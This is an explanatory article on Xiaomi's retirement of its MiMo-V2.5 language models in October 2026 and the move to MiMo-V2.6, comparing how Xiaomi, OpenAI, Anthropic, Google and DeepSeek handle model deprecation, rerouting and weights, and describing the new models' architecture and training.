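# Xiaomi's retirement of the MiMo-V2.5 models and the move to MiMo-V2.6

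## The MiMo models and how developers call them

On 21 October 2026, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi stopped serving two of its AI models, MiMo-V2.5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, to developers. According to Xiaomi's *Model Deprecation*, the company had been redirecting requests for them to two newer models, MiMo-V2.6-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, since 14 October.

Xiaomi makes phones, home appliances and electric cars. MiMo is its family of large language models, AI systems that answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out long tasks with software tools. The first MiMo model came out in April 2025. Anyone can chat with the current models on a Xiaomi website, but the retirement mattered mainly to developers, who use MiMo through an API (application programming interface). An API lets a developer's program send requests to a model that a company hosts.

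Xiaomi measures API use in tokens, the units of text or other data that a model reads and writes. A token is often a short word, and sometimes a punctuation mark or part of a longer word. In a sample reply in Xiaomi's *OpenAI Chat Completions API Compatibility*, 25 English words come to 34 tokens.

Developers can pay for the API in two ways. Under pay-as-you-go, which Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026) covers, they pay per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output. Under the Token Plan, a subscription, they pay a fixed fee for a quota of credits, and each token uses some of them. According to Xiaomi's *Token Plan*, in June 2026 each output token used 600 credits on MiMo-V2.5-Pro and 200 on MiMo-V2.5, and the smallest plan included 4.1 billion credits. Xiaomi had also published both models for download, so developers with enough hardware could run them without the API.

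### The name, the weights and the service

"Model" can mean several things in this story, and the retirement did not affect them all in the same way.

The model name is the text in an API request that specifies which model should answer, such as `mimo-v2.5-pro`. The weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run the model. Xiaomi sells a hosted service, for which it runs the weights on servers, answers requests that use the right model name, and sets the prices, limits and default settings.

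Xiaomi can update the model behind a name without changing the name, so developers get the new model without editing their code. It did this twice in early 2026 with an older model, `mimo-v2-flash`. Xiaomi's *Model Release* records that the February update kept the model name and raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 74.2 to 78.6.

The same weights can also go by several names. In the instructions in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, users who run the downloaded model on a private server request it as `XiaomiMiMo/MiMo-V2.5-Pro`. Alibaba Cloud, which resells access to other companies' models, listed it as `xiaomi/mimo-v2.5-pro`. The listing named Xiaomi as the company running the model, so Alibaba Cloud's customers were presumably using Xiaomi's hosted service under another name.

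What ended on 21 October was two model names, and with them Xiaomi's own API service for the models. The weights stayed public.

### What a request contains

This request follows the example in Xiaomi's *First API Call*, shortened and with a different question:

```json
{
  "model": "mimo-v2.5-pro",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "Suggest a name for my cat."}
  ],
  "max_completion_tokens": 1024,
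  "temperature": 1.0,
  "top_p": 0.95
}
```

The first line gives the model name. When Xiaomi updated its example for the new generation, it changed only this value, to `mimo-v2.6-pro` (*First API Call*, 22 September 2026). The `messages` part holds the text the model should respond to. The remaining lines are optional settings, and Xiaomi's defaults apply to any that a developer leaves out.

`max_completion_tokens` limits how many tokens the model may write. If the model reaches the limit, it stops, even in the middle of a sentence, and the response gives `length` as the reason. Xiaomi's *OpenAI Responses API Compatibility* lists default limits of 131,072 tokens for MiMo-V2.5-Pro and 32,768 for MiMo-V2.5, both retired.

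In thinking mode, which was on by default for both retired models, the model writes out its reasoning before its answer. The API returns this reasoning separately, but its tokens still count towards the token limit. On a hard question, a limit of 1,024 could run out before the answer begins.

`temperature` and `top_p` control how much chance enters into the output. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, *z*, for every token that could come next. The software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. With temperature *T*, the probability of a token is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*):

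p(token) = exp(*z*/*T*) ÷ (the sum of exp(*z*/*T*) over all possible tokens)

A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores and a high one narrows them, so the model picks the most likely token more often at low temperatures. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two probabilities, so a token that was 2.4 times as likely as another becomes 5.76 times as likely.

`top_p` then removes the least likely tokens. The software ranks the tokens from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities from the top until the total reaches `top_p`. It discards the remaining tokens and rescales the probabilities of those it kept to add up to 100%.

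Suppose a model is continuing "She poured herself a cup of", and only four words are possible (each of them a single token):

| Next word | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0, then top_p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 60% | 82% | 62% |
| coffee | 25% | 14% | 26% |
| water | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| soup | 3% | 0.2% | 0% |

In the last column, tea and coffee together reach 85%, which is short of 95%. Adding water brings the total to 97%, so the software keeps those three words and drops soup.

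Developers could adjust these two settings on the retired models only with thinking mode off. With it on, Xiaomi fixed the temperature at 1.0 and `top_p` at 0.95 and ignored any other values in the request. The last two settings in the example above therefore have no effect, because the request leaves thinking mode on and sets them to the values Xiaomi would have used anyway.

### MiMo-V2.5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro

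| | MiMo-V2.5 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in total | 310 billion | 1.02 trillion |
| Parameters active for each token | 15 billion | 42 billion |
| Input | text, images, video, audio | text |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Training data | about 48 trillion tokens | 27 trillion tokens |
| Launch price per million tokens, input / output | $0.40 / $2.00 | $1.00 / $3.00 |
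| Licence | MIT | MIT |

The prices are the ones that Xiaomi charged outside China for inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. Longer inputs cost twice as much.

Parameters are the individual numbers in a model's weights. The table has two counts for each model because both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5*, nearly every layer of MiMo-V2.5 contains 256 blocks of weights called experts, and the model picks 8 of them for each token. MiMo-V2.5-Pro picks 8 out of 384. Some other parts of the model run for every token, so the active share (about 5% for MiMo-V2.5 and 4% for the Pro model) is higher than the share of experts in use. The design reduces the computation per token, which depends mostly on the active parameters, but a server still has to hold all the parameters in memory.

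The active part of the model can change with every token, so a long reply can use far more of the weights than are active for any one token. In its report on the release, the AI news site The Decoder incorrectly describes the active part as fixed for each request.

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's was 1,048,576 tokens on Alibaba Cloud. That would be about 770,000 English words at the ratio of words to tokens in Xiaomi's sample reply, though the ratio varies a lot with the kind of text.

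A model can handle a text poorly even when it fits in the context window. Xiaomi tested this with GraphWalks, a benchmark in which the model answers questions about a large network of linked points that fills the input. On listing the points that link directly to a given one, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 0.92 with 512,000 tokens of input and 0.62 with a million. On the harder task of finding every point a set number of steps away, it scored 0.56 and 0.37 at the same lengths. This was a large improvement over its predecessor, MiMo-V2-Pro, which scored zero on both tasks at a million tokens, but developers with very long documents still had reason to keep the input well below the maximum.

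For many applications, the most important difference was the type of input each model accepted. MiMo-V2.5 is omnimodal, meaning it accepts text, images, video and audio. It has two additional networks, one for visual material and one for sound, that convert their input into a form the main language model can process. MiMo-V2.5-Pro lacks these networks and accepts only text. Xiaomi's list of error codes includes one for sending an image to a model that cannot accept it.

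Xiaomi sold MiMo-V2.5-Pro for long and difficult work, above all programming and agents. An agent is a system in which a model works through a task in many steps, using tools to run code or search the web, for example. In one of Xiaomi's demonstrations, the model wrote a complete compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The task came from a Peking University course and typically takes a student several weeks. MiMo-V2.5-Pro finished in 4.3 hours, using 672 tool calls, and its compiler passed all 233 of the course's hidden tests. In another demonstration, it worked on a video editor for 11.5 hours and produced 8,192 lines of code.

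MiMo-V2.5 was the cheaper, general-purpose option. At launch, Xiaomi recommended it for most ordinary agent tasks, for anything involving images, audio or video, and for applications that needed quick responses. Xiaomi reported that it matched the Pro model on everyday tasks in the company's in-house coding benchmark, at half the cost.

The two models still differed on text. Xiaomi also published scores for the base models, the versions from before the final stages of training. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the Pro base model scored 86.2 and the smaller one 67.7. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, they were almost level, at 37.3 and 36.9. Developers with demanding text tasks probably had good reason to pay for the Pro model, and Xiaomi's *Models* still recommended it in August 2026 for complex reasoning and long documents. An application that needed both strong reasoning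 and image input had to call both models or settle for MiMo-V2.5.

Sources differ on the release date because Xiaomi released the models in two steps. Its release log dates both models to 23 April 2026, when they became available through the API as a public beta. The weights followed a few days later under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and further training without Xiaomi's permission. Xiaomi's announcement of the weights is undated, but it also launched a giveaway of free tokens that began on 28 April. *MiMo V2.5*, a listing by the cloud provider Vultr, gives that day as the release date. Counting from 23 April, the two model names worked for 181 days, though a different model handled the requests for the last seven.

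## Model retirement before October 2026, at Xiaomi and elsewhere

The October retirement was Xiaomi's second. The first was on 30 June 2026, when the company retired four models of the previous generation, MiMo-V2, in the same two steps. First, a newer model starts answering requests for the old model name, and Xiaomi charges the newer model's price. Xiaomi calls this step system replacement, or rerouting. Then, at retirement, requests for the old name start returning an error.

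### Xiaomi's first round, June 2026

| Retired name | Type of model | Released | Replacement | Rerouting began | Days from release to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mimo-v2-pro` | large text model | 18 March 2026 | `mimo-v2.5-pro` | 1 June | 104 |
| `mimo-v2-omni` | text, images and speech | 18 March 2026 | `mimo-v2.5` | 1 June | 104 |
| `mimo-v2-flash` | small, cheap text model | 16 December 2025 | `mimo-v2.5` | 18 June | 196 |
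| `mimo-v2-tts` | text-to-speech | 18 March 2026 | `mimo-v2.5-tts` | 18 or 27 June | 104 |

The last column makes Xiaomi's record look somewhat better than it was, because MiMo-V2-Pro handled requests sent to its name for only 75 days, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro handled them for the remaining 29. MiMo-V2-Flash ran for 184 days before Xiaomi rerouted its requests. Xiaomi set the deadlines at midnight in Beijing, so the four names stopped working at noon on 29 June in New York.

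Xiaomi described the API parameters for `mimo-v2-pro` and `mimo-v2-omni` as "fully adapted", meaning that a request written for the old model would also work with the new one, though the answers could still differ. According to Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro and the Pro model that replaced it were about the same size and had the same context window. MiMo-V2-Pro had also launched at the same prices (Xiaomi, 2026). For users of MiMo-V2-Omni, the context window grew from 256,000 tokens to a million.

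It is unclear how much warning developers had. Xiaomi promises to announce retirements by text message, email and website notice, but it sets no minimum notice period. Its Chinese retirement page, *模型下线* (2026), listed all four models by 12 June. That was 18 days before the model names stopped working, but 11 days after Xiaomi started rerouting two of them. Customers may have received messages earlier.

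### What changed for users of MiMo-V2-Flash

Developers who used `mimo-v2-flash` faced the largest change, because MiMo-V2.5 had different default settings:

| Setting | Default on `mimo-v2-flash` | Default on `mimo-v2.5` |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode | off | on |
| `temperature` | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| `max_completion_tokens` | 65,536 | 32,768 |

On 17 June, a request containing only a model name and a question went to MiMo-V2-Flash, which answered straight away, at a low temperature, and could write up to 65,536 tokens. A day later the same request went to MiMo-V2.5, which wrote out its reasoning first, used a higher temperature, and had half as many tokens for the reasoning and answer combined. Most answers are far shorter than either limit, but very long documents could be cut off.

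The temperature change can have a large effect on which words a model chooses. In the earlier example of a model continuing "She poured herself a cup of", "tea" had a probability of 60% at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.3, with the same scores for each word, it would have a probability of 94%. Two different models would also score the words differently. A low temperature suits programs that sort messages into categories or copy facts out of documents, because developers usually want these programs to give the same output for the same input.

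Xiaomi carried over any settings that a developer had specified, but those settings did not always still apply. If a developer had set the temperature to 0.3 and left thinking mode unspecified, thinking mode came on by default after rerouting. Xiaomi fixes the temperature at 1.0 in that mode, so the 0.3 in the request had no effect. To keep the old behaviour as far as possible, a developer had to turn thinking off explicitly and specify the old temperature and output limit.

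Developers who already used thinking mode had less to adjust. In January, Xiaomi had recommended it to people running MiMo-V2-Flash in the coding tool Claude Code.

MiMo-V2.5 also launched at higher prices than MiMo-V2-Flash: $0.40 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens, up from $0.10 and $0.30. At those prices, the bill for a million requests, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, rises from $250 to $1,400. If the new model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per request, and Xiaomi bills them as output, the bill rises to $3,400. Xiaomi may have changed its prices between launch and June, so the actual increase could have been smaller.

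### The text-to-speech model

Replacing the text-to-speech model changed how an application sounded. MiMo-V2-TTS had a voice called `mimo_default`. Xiaomi mapped this name to the voice 冰糖 ("rock sugar") on its servers in China and to Mia everywhere else. A company with customers both inside and outside China could therefore get two different voices from the same setting.

The Chinese version of Xiaomi's page, dated 12 June, gives 18 June as the start of rerouting, while the English version, dated 9 October, gives 27 June. Xiaomi may have postponed the switch, or one of the dates may be a mistake. If the later date is right, developers lost the old model name three days after hearing a new voice.

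### Where the MiMo-V2 models went

Retirement affected users of the four models differently because Xiaomi had published the weights of only some of them. MiMo-V2-Flash is available on GitHub, according to a Xiaomi FAQ (2026). Wikipedia's article *Xiaomi MiMo* lists the other three as proprietary, so their users could not move them to another host or to their own servers.

However, public weights do not guarantee that anyone will keep hosting a model. Novita AI, which hosts other developers' models, also offered MiMo-V2-Flash. Its *LLM Serverless Model Deprecation Notice* (2026) gave customers seven days to prepare before the company removed the model on 5 June, more than three weeks before Xiaomi retired its own version.

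### How much notice other providers give

Providers use the word "deprecated" differently, which complicates comparisons. At Xiaomi, a deprecated model name no longer works. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a deprecated model still works, but the company has announced plans to retire it. Google also calls a model deprecated when it announces the retirement, though in some recent cases it began rerouting requests on the same day.

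OpenAI has the longest minimum notice of the four large providers compared here. It promises at least six months for generally available models and at least three months for image models and specialised variants, such as those for coding. Preview models, which it offers for early testing, may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons.

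OpenAI does not always seem to keep to these notice periods. GPT-5 got exactly six months' notice, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. But on 14 October OpenAI announced that it would retire several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later. Someone soon started a thread on OpenAI's developer forum complaining that this was "without required notice". The complaint looks justified, because these are not preview models or specialised variants, and OpenAI cites no safety or compliance reason for them in its list of retirements.

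Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. This minimum has become the normal period. Claude Opus 3 got 189 days' notice in 2025, and Claude 2 got 181, but every retirement Anthropic announced in 2026, up to early December, came 60 to 62 days after the announcement.

Anthropic also gives an earliest expected retirement date for each current model, usually about a year after its release. The date for Claude Fable 5.2 is 9 November 2027. Anthropic calls these dates tentative, but they help developers choose a model that is likely to last. Judging by the date in its name, Claude Opus 4.1 was in service for a year, about three and a half times as long as MiMo-V2-Pro.

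Google's commitments are looser. In the June 2026 version of *Gemini deprecations*, Google promises "advance notice" of a model's exact shutdown date, but it sets no minimum notice period for stable models, which it recommends for finished applications. It promises at least two weeks' notice for preview models.

The notice Google actually gives before retiring a model varies widely, according to its release notes (Google, 2026). It announced the end of its Gemini 2.0 models 103 days ahead, but gave 15 days' notice for three video models in June. On 8 October it announced that it had replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash and was already rerouting requests. Google had launched Gemini 3.7 Flash 56 days earlier, at an introductory price that was supposed to last until the end of the year.

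Even a fairly specific assurance from Google can be short-lived. On 18 September, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. On 2 November, it gave notice for two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's announcements. Google began rerouting requests for both on 1 December.

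DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, handles model retirements case by case. In April 2026, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gave three months' notice that two old model names, `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner`, would stop working. In September, it announced the retirement of a newer model, V4 Flash, on the day that model's successor came out, with no earlier warning in the log. DeepSeek had also planned to end service for the larger V4 Pro that month but kept it going "in response to user demand".

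A long notice period is less useful if the recommended replacement will soon be retired too. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* advised users of the image model `gpt-image-1-mini` to move to `gpt-image-2` by 1 December. On 10 November, OpenAI announced that it would retire `gpt-image-2` in February. Developers who had followed the advice promptly would have to move twice. Users of MiMo-V2-Flash who switched to MiMo-V2.5 in June also had to move twice, because Xiaomi retired the MiMo-V2.5 name 113 days after the first round of retirements.

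### Dated names and names that move

Some model names always refer to the same version, and others move to a newer version when one comes out. OpenAI and Anthropic often put a date in the name of a fixed version, as in `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07`, and also offer a shorter name without the date.

This can make retirement notices unclear. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer who had received a notice about `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` asked whether plain `gpt-5-mini` would keep working. Both names stop working on 11 December, according to OpenAI's current list. In its recent notices, Anthropic states that the name without a date retires too.

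Google divides its model names into four groups. Stable names refer to a specific model that usually does not change. Preview names refer to models that Google may withdraw at short notice. Experimental names refer to models that Google considers unsuitable for most finished applications. Names ending in `latest` switch to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. For example, `gemini-flash-latest` switched to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

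DeepSeek has kept a name while changing the model behind it more than the others have. Between May 2024 and April 2026 it changed the model behind `deepseek-chat` eleven times, including twice within eight days in September 2025. It then introduced names with version numbers, such as `deepseek-v4-flash`, but also upgraded the model behind that name. Its current small model is named `deepseek-flash`, again without a version number.

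Xiaomi's names fall in between, with a generation but no date. The February 2026 update to MiMo-V2-Flash, which kept the old name, shows why a developer might want a fixed version. In thinking mode, the share of successful tool calls rose from 64% to 97%, but the score on a creative writing test fell from 90.4 to 85.8, so a story-writing application may have become slightly worse.

### What happens to requests for an old name

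At OpenAI and Anthropic, requests for a retired model normally fail. Anthropic's API returns error 404, the code websites use for a missing page. OpenAI sometimes lets customers keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, which they have to arrange with its sales team.

Google used to do the same in most cases. Its June documentation defines a shut-down model as "completely turned off". There were exceptions. For example, when Google shut down a preview of Gemini 3 Pro in March, it pointed the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since October, rerouting has become common for its stable models too, and Google has announced no date on which these old names will stop working. The rules also depend on where a customer buys access. Google Cloud, the company's separate service for businesses, says that requests for a retired model typically return a 404 error.

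In April, DeepSeek redirected its two old model names to V4 Flash and set 24 July as the day they would stop working. After retiring V4 Flash in September, it rerouted requests "temporarily" without giving an end date.

### What happens to the weights

Anthropic has made the clearest promise about keeping models after retirement, committing to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models about their retirement and keeps the transcripts. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs".

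Preserving a model's weights does not in itself let customers use the model. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it said it would keep available after retirement to paying Claude users and, on request, through the API. Its promise to preserve weights also allows it to make past models publicly available again, which it hopes to do at some point.

OpenAI's and Google's retirement rules contain no equivalent promise. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post addressed to OpenAI, a developer asked whether the company stores or deletes the weights of models such as GPT-4o, but did not ask for access.

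Xiaomi and DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their models. This is more useful to outsiders than a promise to store the weights, because once people have downloaded copies, the model no longer depends on the company. But Xiaomi did not publish the weights of three of the four models it retired in June.

| | Minimum notice | Model names | Requests for an old name | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
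| Xiaomi, June 2026 | none stated | include the generation; the model can change within it | a newer model answers for 3 to 29 days, then they fail | public for MiMo-V2-Flash only |
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | often one with a date and one without | fail | no promise in its retirement rules |
| Anthropic | 60 days | older models have one with a date and one without | fail | kept for at least the company's lifetime |
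| Google (Gemini API) | none for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | stable, preview, latest and experimental | often go to a newer model since October 2026; failed in most earlier cases | no promise in its retirement rules |
| DeepSeek | none stated; 3 months in one case | mostly move to new versions | go to a newer model, in one case with an end date | public for many models |

### Whether to reroute or let requests fail

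The main argument for rerouting is that it keeps programs running. Some developers will miss any notice, however long, because, for example, the email goes to an address nobody reads or the person who wrote the program has left the company. If requests to the old model name fail, an application can stop working for all its users even though the provider has a newer and probably better model available. For a casual chatbot or a tool that drafts emails, most people would presumably prefer the newer model to an error message.

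Rerouting also helps the provider, because it can free the servers running the old model while developers still have time to edit their code. Anthropic gives the need for capacity as its reason for retiring models. Xiaomi no longer needed to run MiMo-V2-Pro for its API customers after 1 June, 29 days before the name expired.

Those 29 days gave developers time to change one line of code, but not to compare the two models, because the old one was already unavailable. Xiaomi advised developers to test the replacement before the switch. Developers could send the same questions to both Pro models only between 23 April, when MiMo-V2.5-Pro came out, and the end of May.

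The case for letting requests to a retired model fail is that nobody gets a different model without knowing it. An error is hard to miss and points to the cause, while a change in the answers can go unnoticed for weeks, and the developer may look for the problem in the wrong place. An unnoticed change is worse for research, because someone who collected answers from `mimo-v2-pro` between mid-May and mid-June would have data from two models under one name. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models they are studying, but with an error they at least know when that has happened.

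The same choice arises with individual settings. Xiaomi ignores a custom temperature in thinking mode and answers anyway. Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its API, which returns an error if a request includes it. An error is more annoying, but the developer finds out that the setting no longer works.

Letting requests to a retired model fail doesn't make developers test the replacement either. A developer whose application has just gone down will probably switch to the recommended model without testing it. Users then get the same untested model that rerouting would have given them, but only after an outage.

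Rerouting does not always keep a program running either. Google warned of breaking changes, which can stop existing code from working, when it rerouted Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. For example, the newer model has a different setting for the amount of thinking and no longer accepts the old sampling settings. Some programs could therefore fail despite the rerouting, and the failure might be more confusing than a plain error from the old name.

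Whether it makes sense to reroute requests from a retired model to its replacement depends largely on how similar the two are. In November, Google rerouted requests for a preview of an embedding model to the finished version. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that a search program can find texts with similar meanings. The two versions had the same price and accepted the same requests, and developers could keep using the lists they had already stored, so there was little reason to make requests for the preview fail. The move from MiMo-V2-Flash to MiMo-V2.5 was a much bigger change, with a new price, three new defaults and a model that reasoned before it answered.

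The kind of model name the developer chose also matters. Someone who chooses `gemini-flash-latest` has agreed to get new models as they come out. But Google advises using a specific stable model in a finished application, and rerouting `gemini-3.5-flash` overrides the choice of a developer who followed that advice. Where a provider offers both kinds of name, it seems better to let requests for the fixed one fail rather than reroute them, provided developers have had enough time with both models. GPT-5 users could still call the old model for six months after the announcement. Users of MiMo-V2-Flash had 56 days between the release of MiMo-V2.5 and the start of rerouting, and for most of that time they may not have known that a switch was coming.

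## The replacement models of September 2026 and how they differ from MiMo-V2.5

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro and MiMo-V2.6-Flash on 21 September 2026, according to technology journalist Carl Franzen's *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026). Just over three weeks later, it started rerouting requests to them. Each new model is almost identical in size and basic design to the one it replaced. Most of the known differences come from training, which Xiaomi describes in a technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

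| | MiMo-V2.5 | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total / active | 310 billion / 15 billion | same | 1.02 trillion / 42 billion | same |
| Layers | 48 | 48 | 70 | 70 |
| Experts per layer, total / used | 256 / 8 | same | 384 / 8 | same |
| Pre-training tokens | about 48 trillion | 48 trillion | 27 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Input | text, images, video, audio | same | text | text, images, video, audio |
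| Context window | 1 million tokens | same | 1 million tokens | same |

The four models also share an unusual arrangement of attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In most layers, attention reaches back only 128 tokens. The remaining layers (9 in the smaller models and 10 in the larger ones) cover the whole context. Only these layers have to store attention data for the entire text, which, by Xiaomi's figures, reduces the storage needed for that data almost sevenfold in MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

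### Whether MiMo-V2.6 continues from MiMo-V2.5

The matching sizes suggest that Xiaomi trained the V2.5 base models further, but Xiaomi does not state this in the technical report. It mentions "our base model" without saying whether that model was new.

The token counts are the best evidence that Xiaomi built MiMo-V2.6-Pro by teaching the old text model to handle other inputs. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which accepts only text, on 27 trillion tokens. It trained MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 27 trillion tokens of text, followed by 3 trillion that also included images, video and sound. The smaller models were both trained on about 48 trillion tokens. For MiMo-V2.6-Flash, 26 trillion of these were text and 22 trillion were mixed material.

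Xiaomi lists 729 million parameters for the image network of MiMo-V2.5 and 681 million for that of the new models, though both have 28 layers. The newer count leaves out the part that connects the network to the language model, which may explain the difference. The two documents also disagree about which kind of attention layer in the smaller model has 8 key-value heads (the parts that store information about earlier tokens) and which has 4. If MiMo-V2.6-Flash does continue from MiMo-V2.5, one document must have these numbers reversed.

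Xiaomi could also have trained new models from scratch with the same design and the same number of tokens. Continued training seems more likely, because starting over would have meant repeating the most expensive part of the work within a few months. Anyone with the published weights could probably check by comparing them, since separately trained models end up with unrelated weights even when their designs match.

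The answer affects how similar developers should expect the new model to be to the old one. A model made by training the old one further would probably contain much of the same factual knowledge and have some of the same gaps, even if it behaved differently.

### Images and sound in the Pro model

Unlike MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the Pro model that replaced it accepts images, video and audio. Xiaomi lists this as the main effect of the switch.

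MiMo-V2.6 divides an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The image network analyses the squares and then merges them in groups of four, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels therefore becomes 1,024 tokens, unless the software resizes it first. In video, each token also spans two frames.

An audio network converts sound into 25 frames per second and describes each frame with 20 codes from a fixed set. A second network combines every four frames into one token, which gives 6.25 tokens per second, or 375 for a minute of speech.

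In both cases, a small connecting network then converts the result into the form the language model uses for text, which in MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a list of 6,144 numbers per token. After that, the model handles words, pictures and sounds as a single sequence.

Xiaomi trained the image network on more than 4 trillion image tokens, together with a small language model, before attaching it to MiMo-V2.6. It trained the first audio network on 20 million hours of recordings. The language model then learned to use the output of these networks from mixed material, which made up 46% of pre-training for MiMo-V2.6-Flash but only 10% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The larger model is therefore not necessarily the better choice for an application that mainly works with images or sound.

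### Training on agent work, and 4-bit weights

After pre-training, Xiaomi prepared both models for work as agents in a stage it calls mid-training. The training data included records of agents carrying out coding, research, visual and general tasks, along with ordinary text, whole code repositories, images, video and audio. Most of the computation used examples of up to 256,000 tokens, and Xiaomi then extended the length to a million. It had extended MiMo-V2.5 to that length later in training, while teaching the model from example answers and agent tasks.

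Xiaomi also changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights after each batch of examples. In early experiments, the old optimizer became less efficient as batches grew, and Xiaomi planned to use very large batches in the next stage. Other researchers had found that switching optimizers could damage a model, but Xiaomi saw no sudden rise in errors. Changing optimizers at this point would make sense if Xiaomi was working with base models it already had.

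Mid-training also prepared the models to run with 4-bit weights, whereas Xiaomi had used mainly 8-bit numbers for the V2.5 models. In the new format, MXFP4, each block of 32 weights shares a scale, and every weight in the block must equal that scale multiplied by 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. For example, if the scale is 1/8, a weight of 0.3 is 2.4 times the scale, so it rounds to 2 times the scale, or 0.25.

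Rounding a finished model this coarsely can make it worse. Xiaomi instead used quantization-aware training, in which the model computes with rounded weights while the software adjusts a more precise copy. Over time, the weights become ones that still work well after rounding. Later, when Xiaomi ran the models during reinforcement learning, it used 4-bit numbers for the experts, which hold most of the parameters. Xiaomi says the method preserves quality but gives no scores with and without it.

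### Writing several tokens at once

The new models also have a different speculative decoder, a small network that guesses the next few tokens so that the main model can check them together. Checking several tokens takes little longer than generating one because the server has to read many weights from memory either way.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of", and the small network predicts "tea and sat down by the window". The main model checks all seven words in one pass. If its own choices match the first four words but its fifth is "at" instead of "by", it keeps "tea and sat down", adds "at" and discards the rest, so one pass produces five words. If the software does the checking exactly, the small network's predictions affect only the speed, not the main model's choice of words.

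The V2.5 models used three small modules for this, each guessing one more token. The decoder in MiMo-V2.6, based on a design called DFlash, guesses seven tokens in a single step. If the main model accepts each guess with probability *p*, and the guesses are independent, the average number of tokens per pass with *k* guesses is:

1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ᵏ

At *p* = 0.8, this gives 2.95 tokens for three guesses and 4.16 for seven. In practice, later guesses are harder to get right, and unused guesses waste computation. During reinforcement learning, Xiaomi used a shorter block of six tokens, which gave about 6% more overall output than a block of eight. The main model accepted runs 31.3% longer on average than with the old method.

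Measured speeds rose by more than that. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured MiMo-V2.6-Pro at about 134 tokens per second, according to Franzen. Its *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives 46 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro with thinking mode off. Speed also depends on hardware and server load, so the decoder may account for only part of the gap.

The 4-bit weights and the DFlash decoder were not exclusive to the new generation. Xiaomi also published a version of MiMo-V2.5-Pro that has both.

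### The reinforcement learning run

Xiaomi emphasises reinforcement learning (RL) more than any other part of the training. In RL, a model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The V2.5 models also went through RL. For MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, safety and tool use, then taught a single model to imitate them. For V2.6, it put most of the effort into one large run per model that mixed many kinds of task.

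Each run had 30 steps. In each step, the model received 1,568 tasks and attempted each one 16 times, for 25,088 attempts per step and 752,640 per run. An attempt averaged about 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, as much as a long book, because most tasks required the model to use tools over many turns. Coding made up 68% of the training mix, visual design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4%, and following information in a long context 3%.

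The training run for MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost about $2.62 million, or roughly $3.50 per attempt, and the one for MiMo-V2.6-Flash cost about $850,000, or roughly $1.10 per attempt. Each run took less than six days. For the Pro model, 43.8% of the money went to generating the attempts, 43.5% to adjusting the weights, and 12.7% to grading.

One problem came from the router, the part of a mixture-of-experts model that chooses which experts process each token. When Xiaomi let RL adjust the router of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the work became concentrated in fewer experts. In the layer Xiaomi examined, the share of nearly idle experts rose from 0.5% to 22% in 20 steps. Restoring the original router fixed the imbalance without changing the model's scores. Xiaomi therefore froze the router for the final run, which still trained the experts.

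Xiaomi also varied the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its context. It trained on simple harnesses of its own and tested on three others, including Codex and Claude Code, which many programmers use. On DeepSWE, a test of long software development tasks, the average success rate in these three harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%. Because they weren't used in training, the improvement is more likely to carry over to developers' own tools.

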